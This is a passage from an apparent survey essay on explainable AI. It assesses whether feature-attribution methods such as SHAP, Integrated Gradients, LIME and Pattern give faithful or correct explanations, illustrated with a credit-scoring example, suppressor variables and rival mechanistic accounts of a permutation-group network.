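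Maps of the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, did change, as did those of GradCAM, which applies a similar idea to a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Its maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model.

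In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. If a method gives similar explanations for such a network and one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining what connects the images to their labels.

For some methods, the result depends on how one compares the maps. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized. The maps stayed similar to the eye and by a rank correlation that ignores plus and minus signs, but a rank correlation that includes the signs fell to about zero almost at once. Integrated Gradients multiplies the summed gradients by the difference between the image and the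 baseline, so the image's shape remains in the map whatever the network does.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. The program that prints "debt: 1, everything else: 0" for every applicant would fail the test, since its output never changes. But passing is not sufficient. A program that scrambled the model's weights into arbitrary importance scores would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

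### Axioms

Some researchers try to avoid these difficulties by first choosing rules that a good attribution must obey, then proving that a method obeys them. Integrated Gradients was designed to satisfy *sensitivity*. If a case differs from the baseline in only one input and the model's output differs too, that input must get a nonzero attribution. An input that never affects the output must get zero. Integrated Gradients also provably satisfies *completeness*, which is another name for SHAP's local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline.

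Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof for SHAP has an older counterpart in game theory that uses four axioms. One is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. Symmetry requires that two inputs which always contribute equally get equal shares. The dummy axiom gives zero to an input that never contributes. Additivity requires that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

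In the loan model, the applicant's income and debt together lower her score by 0.06 more than the sum of their separate effects. Under these axioms, the Shapley value gives half of that 0.06 to each input. This is a fair way for partners to share a cost, but if the applicant brought either input back to its typical value, the whole 0.06 would disappear.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a case in which this division changes what a bank tells people. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values to pick the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4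 points equally between the two interacting factors, so each gets 2, and a letter with room for two reasons will mention late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unmentioned factors would lower the applicant's risk by 4 points, more than correcting either of the ones in the letter. If the bank had misrecorded how much credit the applicant uses, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check.

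The attributions in this example satisfy every axiom and are true as statements about shares, but the applicant cannot learn from them what she would most want to know. Axioms constrain the form of an answer, and someone still has to show that it answers a question people ask.

### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gap can be as wide as possible. The proof concerns what would happen to the output if one input changed somewhat, a question people often use attributions to answer.

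For example, suppose a bank's model has debt as its only input, gives our applicant a score of 0.48, and averages 0.70 across the baseline. Completeness then requires debt's attribution to be −0.22, because no other input can account for any of the difference. In one model that fits this description, paying off a little debt raises her score. In another, which has learned some odd pattern, paying off a little lowers it, and only a much larger repayment would raise it. Every complete method gives −0.22 for both models, so she cannot use the attribution to work out which one she faces.

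The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every attribution method that is complete and also *linear*, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about.
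- The class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood, it includes the models that behave that way there and consist of two joined linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a common type meet this condition once they reach a moderate size.

Now take any two behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income", and any rule for guessing between them from the attributions. Let the rule's *specificity* be its chance of guessing right on the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and its *sensitivity* (nothing to do with the axiom) be the same for the second. The theorem states that

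specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignored the attributions and tossed a coin would do just as well, scoring one half on each. For any attribution and any chosen behaviour near the applicant, the proof constructs a model that has both. It does this by changing the model outside the neighbourhood until the baseline average comes out right. So a model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can have the same attribution.

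The paper proves that methods with both completeness and linearity guarantee nothing about this kind of question. Caraker and colleagues wrongly cite it as proving that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed in the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable for the models that banks actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and experiments. They prove that for a family of very simple one-input models, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time on average. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images.

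For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 cases. They then moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and asked whether the attribution had predicted which direction would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. On the tables, simpler local methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was near chance. (The image results may be less damaging than they sound, since the experiment treated each pixel as an input, and few people want to know about a single pixel.)

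A theorem also supports simple local methods. For sufficiently small changes to an input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to that input, while complete and linear methods may not. But an applicant rarely wants to know about changes that small.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 per cent probability that a model responds to a small change in ten pixels, with no false alarms. That many runs take little compute for a bank with a small model but a lot for a very large model, and the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

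None of this makes an attribution false. Income's −0.05 is its Shapley share of the gap. But this faithful number misleads a reader who takes it to mean that a small raise would improve her score.

### Metrics that disagree

*Unifying VXAI* reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics for the quality of explanations into 41 groups. Eighteen groups are meant to measure faithfulness (which the review calls fidelity), and three more are partly meant to. Seventy-five publications contribute tests that remove or alter inputs in the order given by an explanation, ten contribute retraining tests, and five contribute parameter randomisation tests. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with data that people have annotated or constructed to have a known answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to comparisons with annotated data, because an explanation scores higher when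 it highlights what a person would. The review also finds that few metrics have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

Having 21 metrics is a problem because they can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model that has four features and an output of 20. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output to 8, 17, 18 or 19, respectively. With only two features left, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4.

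Three explanations, A, B and C, are scored on three metrics. Infidelity compares each feature's attribution with the effect of removing that feature. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's output when only the two top-ranked features remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those two features are removed, and a large fall is good.

| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
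|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first once, so their ranking reverses. The model isn't a strange one, since adding a feature never lowers its output. Because the example was built to produce a reversal, it shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do.

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by breaking each metric into three choices. *Comparisons* are the altered inputs on which the researcher runs the model. The *assessment* is what she counts as a good result on each input, such as a large fall in the output. *Aggregation* is how she combines the results, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight published metrics in this form. Comprehensiveness and the averaged removal test, for example, differ only in their comparisons.

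Shanklin and colleagues think that all eight metrics require an explanation to be true of the model's behaviour, but that a list of numbers can be interpreted as different claims about that behaviour. They therefore don't attribute the disagreement to rival concepts of faithfulness or to noisy measurements of the same quantity. "Features 1 and 2 matter most" could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In the example, removing features 1 and 2 lowers the output from 20 to 6, but on their own they support an output of only 1.

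This is a convincing account of the metrics it covers. The case against rival concepts is weaker, because the framework includes only metrics that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the internal mechanism does have a rival concept, but the framework excludes her tests from the start, along with retraining. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to attributions and selected features.

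If they are right, the choice of metric should depend on what the explanation will be used to claim. US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, which means explaining why the bank refused them instead of approving them. So the baseline should be someone who only just qualified. The official commentary on the rules suggests a similar baseline in one of its methods, which compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every input, although their procedure allows other choices. The law does not settle how to treat factors that interact, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open, along with how to justify the assessment and the aggregation.

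### Whether a faithful explanation would be the model itself

Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes includes an objection to the first view. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere. People who rely on it will not know where, which is one of her reasons for preferring readable models.

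Jacovi and Goldberg accept much of this. They say an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from the model's reasoning. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and consider it unproductive to keep publishing papers that refute individual methods by counterexample. But they do not accept that readable models are exempt. Researchers once treated attention weights, which set how much each word influences another in a language model, as a built-in explanation, and later work cast doubt on that.

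Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be reliable for judging whether film reviews are favourable but not for answering questions. Or it might be reliable only for some inputs, so that a bank could use it for ordinary applicants but not for unusual ones. They left it to others to define the scale. Explanation A above is perfectly faithful by one metric but the worst of the three explanations by the other two metrics, which suggests that there will be no single scale.

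A better reply to Rudin is that an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "With typical debt and nothing else changed, you would have scored 0.71" is true of the loan model, even though it reproduces very little of the model. Her argument works best against an explanation that imitates the model over a range of cases, as LIME's simple model does. If the imitation matches the model in nine cases out of ten, it is wrong about the tenth. A narrow claim that answers one stated question avoids this problem because it doesn't cover other cases, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

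The applicant, however, cannot run the model, so she has to trust the bank's figure of 0.71. With a points table, she could add up the points herself.

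## Second view: a correct explanation answers a formally stated question

On the second view, an explanation is correct if it gives a true answer to a question stated precisely in advance. Faithfulness to the model is then only one kind of correctness, because many questions people ask are partly about the world. Haufe and colleagues argue for this view in four steps.

1. A number attached to a feature means nothing until someone gives it a formal interpretation. LIME's inventors, for instance, never define which features would be the right ones to highlight, so whatever the algorithm highlights is important by definition.
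2. People use explanations to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change to get a better outcome. All of these purposes require information about how the data came about.
3. Most feature attribution methods don't supply this information. They give importance to features that are unrelated to what the model predicts.
4. So these methods cannot reliably serve the purposes people use them for, and researchers should state a problem formally before they design a method to solve it.

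The first step is hard to deny, since SHAP assigned our loan applicant's income −0.05, LIME assigned it −0.07, and both numbers were right. The second and third steps are more controversial.

To make the third step testable, Haufe and colleagues use the statistical association property (SAP). Call the quantity that developers train a model to predict its target, such as whether a borrower repays. A method has the SAP if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target:

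feature j gets importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

The SAP is a one-way implication, so a method that has it may still miss features that matter, or even ignore the model. The program that prints "debt: 1, everything else: 0" for every applicant has the SAP as long as debt is associated with repayment. Haufe and colleagues accept that the SAP is not sufficient for a correct explanation, but they think it is necessary for all the purposes in step 2.

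### A feature that helps without being informative

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and that healthy blood pressure rises with age. A model predicts the disease better from blood pressure and age together than from blood pressure alone, because it can adjust for whether a patient's blood pressure is high for her age. Age is a suppressor variable here, meaning it is independent of the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

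Haufe and colleagues reduce this situation to two features in what they call Example A. The target Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The features are

X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero. X₁ is like an instrument that picks up a signal along with interference, and X₂ is like a second instrument that picks up only interference. X₂ is independent of Z. But if the two noises are correlated, X₂ helps a model to estimate how much of X₁ is interference.

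Let the noise variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation 0.8. The best estimate of H₁ is then 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) × X₂, or about 1.01 X₂. The best model subtracts this from X₁ and checks whether the result is positive. Scaled so that their squares add up to one, its weights are about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂, so the feature that is independent of the target gets the larger weight in absolute value.

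The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288, which raises the model's accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent. If a researcher sets X₂ to its mean, accuracy falls back to 87 per cent, so X₂ counts as important under a removal test. Retraining the model without X₂ doesn't change this result, because no model can exceed 87 per cent with X₁ alone.

In one case, Z is +1, but interference has pushed the readings down to X₁ = −0.2 and X₂ = −1.0. The best guess from X₁ alone would be −1. The full model corrects for the interference and outputs +0.57, so it gets the right answer. The table shows what several methods report about this model.

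| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the model's weights) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −0.14 | +0.71 |
| SHAP, taking their correlation into account | +0.20 | +0.37 |
| Smallest change that reverses the output | −0.40 | +0.41 |
| Fall in accuracy when set to its mean | 47 points | 10 points |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Only Pattern assigns no importance to X₂, the suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives general formulas for this example and finds that several other methods also assign importance to the suppressor: LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy), partial dependence plots (which show the average output at each value of a feature), and gradient-based methods that pass "relevance" backwards through a neural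 network. These results establish the third step of the argument for this kind of data.

The paper also finds a few methods that give X₂ exactly zero, and it attributes their success to their use of the training data's statistics. That can't be the whole reason, because the version of SHAP that accounts for correlation also uses those statistics, yet it gives X₂ a nonzero score. Its score includes how much X₂ adds once X₁ is known.

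An example with two features and a simple formula cannot show how often suppressors cause problems in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are common in real datasets but support this only with examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) is more cautious, saying that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields.

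### Removing an influence by using it

Example B is simpler and has two features: X₂, which is independent of the target Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds them, which gives Y exactly. The model puts as much weight on X₂ as on X₁, yet its output is independent of X₂. Haufe and colleagues say that such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

Suppose a bank's records understate every woman's ability to repay by one point and overstate every man's by one point, and that men and women are equally able to repay. Let X₂ be +1 for women and −1 for men. The best model adds X₂ to the recorded figure to recover each person's true ability. An attribution method will assign importance to sex. If a regulator responds by making the bank delete sex from the model, every woman will score two points less than an equally able man.

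*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a similar point about a loan model for which LIME highlights age. The model may be using age to correct other variables that predict default. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude that age predicts default.

### True to the model or true to the data

One can object that the attributions to X₂ are true. The model in Example A puts a weight of −0.71 on X₂, and a developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know that. If she deleted X₂ because Pattern gave it an attribution of zero, her model would make about four times as many errors.

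Haufe and colleagues largely concede this. They say that most attribution methods are meant to identify the features a model uses, and that a developer may want this information for pruning. They reply that it doesn't explain why the model uses a feature or what role the feature plays in the data. That is true, but their concession makes their heading "Current XAI does not serve desired purposes" too sweeping.

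Researchers had already had a version of this argument about Shapley values. To calculate one, a program has to decide what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. There are two common ways to do this:

- The *interventional* method fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, as if they were unrelated.
- The *observational* or *conditional* method fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones. If it knows that someone has a large mortgage, it will assume a fairly high income.

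Some critics object that interventional values depend on the model's output for impossible cases, and others that observational values can credit features that are not inputs to the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the second problem in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, and interventional values gave it no credit, but observational values gave it some because it is correlated with inputs such as waist size.

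Chen and colleagues think that neither method is right in general. They argue that a refused loan applicant wants an explanation that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes wants one that is true to the data, and they support each claim with an experiment.

For the loan case, they trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount.

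The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did, because it spread credit to genes the model had ignored. However, interventional values did about as well when applied to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas calculating the observational values took six hours.

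*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly concludes that the two kinds of Shapley value answer different questions and that any paper reporting Shapley values should specify which kind. This supports the second view.

But an explanation can be "true to the data" without having the SAP. In Example A, observational SHAP gives the suppressor a value of +0.37. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends such values for finding which features carry information about the model's prediction. The SAP instead concerns the information each feature carries, on its own, about the target.

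### Whether the SAP is necessary

Considering each feature on its own creates a serious problem when features matter only in combination. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and is on when the switches are in the same position and off otherwise. If people leave each switch up or down at random, the position of either switch is statistically independent of the light. A method with the SAP must therefore give both switches zero importance, although together they determine whether the light is on.

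This undermines the claim that the SAP is necessary for scientific discovery. Haufe and colleagues' own example of a discovery is a disease that depends on an interaction between several unknown genetic factors. If two genes interact as the switches do, a method with the SAP cannot find them.

The light example also shows that the SAP is not necessary for finding out what to change, since flipping either switch always changes the light. The SAP is not sufficient either. In Example A, X₁ is strongly associated with the target, but it is an effect of the target, so tampering with the reading would not change what the instrument is measuring.

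For checking models and data, the answer depends on what someone wants to check:

- A developer who asks whether her model has picked up a misleading clue needs to know whether the feature is associated with the target. Here the SAP is a reasonable requirement.
- A regulator who enforces a rule that lenders must not consult an applicant's sex needs to know only whether the model reads it. One who enforces a rule against unequal scores needs to know how the scores are distributed. The model in Example B breaks the first rule and satisfies the second.
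- Someone who suspects an error in her file needs to know about suppressors. In the single case from Example A, the right answer depended on X₂. If a clerk had recorded it as 0 instead of −1.0, the output would have been −0.14, and the model would have got the case wrong. An explanation that gave X₂ zero would have told her not to bother checking it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that considering features one at a time is not enough, and their main example shows how hard it is to do better. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Her reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate she ate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise. Suppose the reading is 129. If she ate 20 grams, her reading without diabetes would be about 93, so the probability that she has diabetes is about 99 per cent. If she ate 100 grams, her reading without diabetes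 would be about 125, so the probability is about 0.03 per cent. Both probabilities use the paper's figures for the noise and for how common diabetes is.

Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a reader might mistake for a sign that large breakfasts protect against it. To prevent this mistake, Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, which measure a feature's importance by calculating what would happen if someone set the other features to particular values instead of observing them. Setting a glucose reading by hand would break its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so knowing the reading would no longer make breakfast informative about diabetes. cc-Shapley values therefore give breakfast zero and assign the credit for the correction to the glucose reading.

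In another simulated example, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values wrongly indicated that it lowered the risk, but the cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

To calculate cc-Shapley values, a researcher needs to know which variables cause which. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that this usually requires expert knowledge, that their method becomes impractical with many features, and that it does not apply directly to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

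They prove that cc-Shapley gives zero importance to any feature with no direct or indirect causal connection to the target. This property is close to the SAP but not identical. Each light switch is causally connected to the light without being statistically associated with it. cc-Shapley correctly gives both switches importance, so it lacks the SAP as defined above.

Even so, zero is the wrong number for a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis depends on what this patient said about her breakfast, because it depends almost entirely on that.

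### Methods built to ignore suppressors

Pattern, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014, is the simplest of the methods that give suppressors a score of zero. It scores each feature by its covariance with the linear model's output across the data, rather than by how the features combine to produce that output. In Example A, the score for X₂ is 0.70 times its covariance with X₁, minus 0.71 times its own variance, which is exactly zero.

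Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to complex models with a method called PatternLocal. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a simple linear model around the case, as LIME does.
2. Run that simple model on real training cases, giving more weight to those near the case.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the simple model's output, divided by the variance of that output.

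In the third step, Gjølbye and colleagues use the simple model's output instead of the true answers because they want to explain the model and not just the task. The method needs the training data and enough cases near the one being explained, so it would work poorly for an unusual loan applicant.

The proof that PatternLocal gives a suppressor a score of exactly zero in a three-feature example is flawed, because it uses the features' covariances across the whole population, whereas the method uses covariances near the case. The two agree if the neighbourhood is very wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, and PatternLocal's scores become proportional to LIME's weights, including the weight on the suppressor. The suppressor's average score was close to zero in the paper's simulation, so the method can work with a suitable neighbourhood, but the proof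 doesn't guarantee it.

The other two features in that example interact in the same way as the light switches. Neither is associated with the target on its own, but PatternLocal gives importance to both. Like cc-Shapley, it does something more useful than the SAP requires.

### Whether there is a true explanation to find

When Biecek and Samek reject the idea of a "true explanation", they have in mind tests that compare an explanation with an answer key, such as an outline of the tumour on an X-ray. They give three reasons against such tests:

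- For some problems, nobody can construct an answer key.
- If the explanation doesn't match the key, the model may be at fault instead of the explanation.
- Some decisions may have several equally valid explanations.

Defenders of the second view can accept all three reasons, because they make correctness relative to a question. The first reason shows that we sometimes cannot check an answer, but the answer can still be true. The second reason treats "where is the tumour?" and "which part of the image affected the output?" as the same question. The outline can be used to check answers to the first question only. As for the third reason, suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with very high debt or a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. "Your debt was enough for a refusal" and "your bankruptcy was enough for a refusal" are both true, and a complete answer would mention both.

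The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Haufe and colleagues say that there can be several notions of explanation and of correctness. Biecek and Samek accept that answer keys may be appropriate in highly controlled settings. They also prefer to think of explaining as an interactive process, and such a process can include a series of precise questions.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Haufe and colleagues rely on artificial data, because nobody knows which features of real data are truly associated with the target. The XAI-TRIS benchmark, which Gjølbye and colleagues used to test PatternLocal, contains images of Tetris-like block shapes mixed with random noise. A model has to classify each image by its shapes, and the correct explanation is the set of pixels that the shapes occupy. In one version, nearby noise pixels are correlated, which turns parts of the background into suppressors.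 PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods, but Gjølbye and colleagues had first tuned each method's settings on images from the benchmark. Someone with real data has no images with known correct explanations to tune on.

Biecek and Samek's second reason is a problem for this kind of benchmark. The designers know where the shapes are, but they don't know which pixels a trained network relies on. A network might recognise a shape from one corner, and an explanation that correctly highlighted only that corner would get a lower score.

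The same difficulty affects an experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026). *Feature salience* trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs, using three versions of the data. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared.

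The networks that could use the watermark did so. On new images with the same pattern, they scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 92 per cent of the time. This fell to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats. An explanation method should therefore show that these networks relied on the watermark much more than the others did.

The five methods in the experiment did not. Whenever a test image had a watermark, they highlighted it, even for networks that had never seen one in training. The presence of the watermark accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in how much importance its area received. Whether it had been a useful clue in training accounted for 3 per cent at most. The highlighted images looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. (In a well-known study from 2019, researchers used one of these methods to discover that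 a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. They may well have been right about that model, but the highlighting alone was weak evidence.)

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in an image. This is probably right, since the results closely resemble edge detection. But their experiment only establishes which networks could learn from the watermark, and the watermark also affected networks that had been trained without it. Their accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent when half the test images had a watermark. An explanation that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been partly true of the model, even though the watermark had no connection to cats or dogs.

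Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data cannot cover every realistic situation. They regard benchmarks as partial validation and a good source of counterexamples. If a method fails on simple data, using it needs to be justified, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on a bank's records.

### Starting from the question

Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Haufe and colleagues think that researchers should decide what a method is for before they invent it. They propose six steps:

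1. Find out what information the people concerned need.
2. Turn each need into a formal problem with formal requirements.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data with known answers.
6. Improve secondary qualities, such as robustness and ease of understanding.

Software engineers already work in roughly this way. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) treats explainability as a requirement that developers must specify for particular groups of people, and proposes adding correctness to the definition of explainability.

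Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The regulator asked whether sex unduly affects the bank's decisions. Two precise versions of that question are "Does the score change if we change only the entry for sex?" and "Do equally able men and women get the same scores?" For the model in Example B, the answer to both is yes, so the model fails on the first version and passes on the second. No theorem can settle which version the regulator should have asked, so a method can pass the remaining steps and still answer the wrong question. Haufe and colleagues admit that nobody can readily prove a formalisation correct, and they recommend seeking consensus among experts from different disciplines and professions.

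Their main example of successful formalisation is algorithmic recourse, which means telling someone what she could do to get a different decision. Karimi and colleagues stated this as an optimisation problem in 2021. In the loan case, it is to find the action *a* that minimises

cost(*a*), subject to score(applicant after *a*) ≥ 0.60.

"Applicant after *a*" includes everything the action causes. An ordinary counterfactual would raise our applicant's income to the typical level and hold her debt fixed, which raises her score only to 0.56. But suppose a better-paid job would also let her reduce her debt to the typical level. She would then score 0.73, and taking the job would get her the loan.

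Once Karimi and colleagues had stated the problem, they could prove what a solution requires. In general, the bank would need a complete and accurate model of how the applicant's circumstances affect each other, which it cannot learn from past applications alone. They then developed methods that need only partial knowledge of these effects.

Even a perfect solution would answer only the question in the formula, which is about the score. Haufe and colleagues point out that the recommended action may change a suppressor or an effect of the target and so leave the target unchanged. The applicant could follow the bank's advice, get the loan, and be no more likely to repay it.

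## Third view: rival explanations should be judged by scientific virtues

On the third view, explaining a model is like explaining anything else in nature. Researchers propose hypotheses about how the model works, and when more than one fits their observations, they should prefer the one with the virtues that scientists look for in a theory, such as simplicity and success on new data. The view is most useful when two explanations fit the same model but contradict each other.

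### Two explanations of one network

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. Doing one permutation after another always has the same result as some single permutation. Researchers have trained small neural networks to output the label of that single permutation when given the labels of the two being combined.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. The predicted scores explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's actual scores. When Chughtai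 and colleagues kept only the predicted part of the scores, the network's error on new cases (its test loss) fell by 70 per cent.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. In their account, each neuron corresponds to a set of permutations called a coset, such as all those that move the first card to the last place. The neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for the second, and the two cancel out exactly when the combination of the inputs belongs to the set. If the neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer in the set. With enough of these neurons, it can rule out every answer but one.

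They tested this account by altering 128 networks. If only the cancellation of the two numbers matters, reversing both signs should leave accuracy intact, while reversing one should sharply reduce it. Accuracy was 100 per cent with both signs reversed and zero with one reversed. They also argued that their rivals' evidence fits the coset account, because a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those the matrix account predicts.

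Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. In the main example, each permutation's matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors. This explains why the neurons' values are built from matrix entries, as the first team found, and why they are constant on cosets, as the second team found.

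So both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The first had not explained the multiplication step. The second had tested its coset account with interventions that were weaker evidence than they looked. When Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it.

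Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this episode in *Evaluating Explanations* to argue that researchers need systematic criteria for choosing between explanations. The episode illustrates that need well, although better observation did more to settle the dispute than any general criterion did.

### Disagreement without contradiction

Developers face what looks like the same problem whenever two attribution methods give different results for one case. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and found that data scientists often encountered it without a principled way to resolve it. One of their measures is the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common. In the Wells Fargo example, neither of the two factors with the largest Shapley values is among the two whose correction would lower the risk most, so that share is zero.

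Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions, and the developer can't use scientific virtues to decide which question to ask. She also shouldn't take a vote among methods, because they may share a fault, as the five methods that highlighted every watermark did. The two accounts of the permutation network are a harder case because both are meant to answer the same question, which is what steps the network carries out.

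Explanations can also differ because the models differ, as when retraining reverses a ranking of income and debt. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, and later researchers have called it model indeterminacy. The applicant needs an explanation of the model the bank used, but a researcher studying why borrowers default cannot tell from accuracy alone which model to use.

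Indeterminacy affects the permutation networks too. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points learned different numbers of matrix systems, in different orders. They concluded that general principles may carry over between networks, but that interpreting one network isn't enough to understand them all.

### When a description is true of a network

To call one account of a mechanism true and another false, researchers need to know what would make an account true. The theory of causal abstraction provides a formal answer. A simple description is a constructive abstraction of a network if researchers can assign a separate group of neurons to each variable, and interventions on the variables systematically correspond to interventions on the neurons.

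In the loan model, for example, our applicant's address adds 0.03 to the score whatever the income and debt, so one could describe the model as computing a subtotal from income and debt and then adjusting it for address. Her subtotal is 0.45, and the typical applicant's is 0.70. To test the description, a researcher runs the network on the typical applicant and copies the values of the neurons that supposedly hold the subtotal into a run on our applicant. If the description is correct, the score should be 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73.

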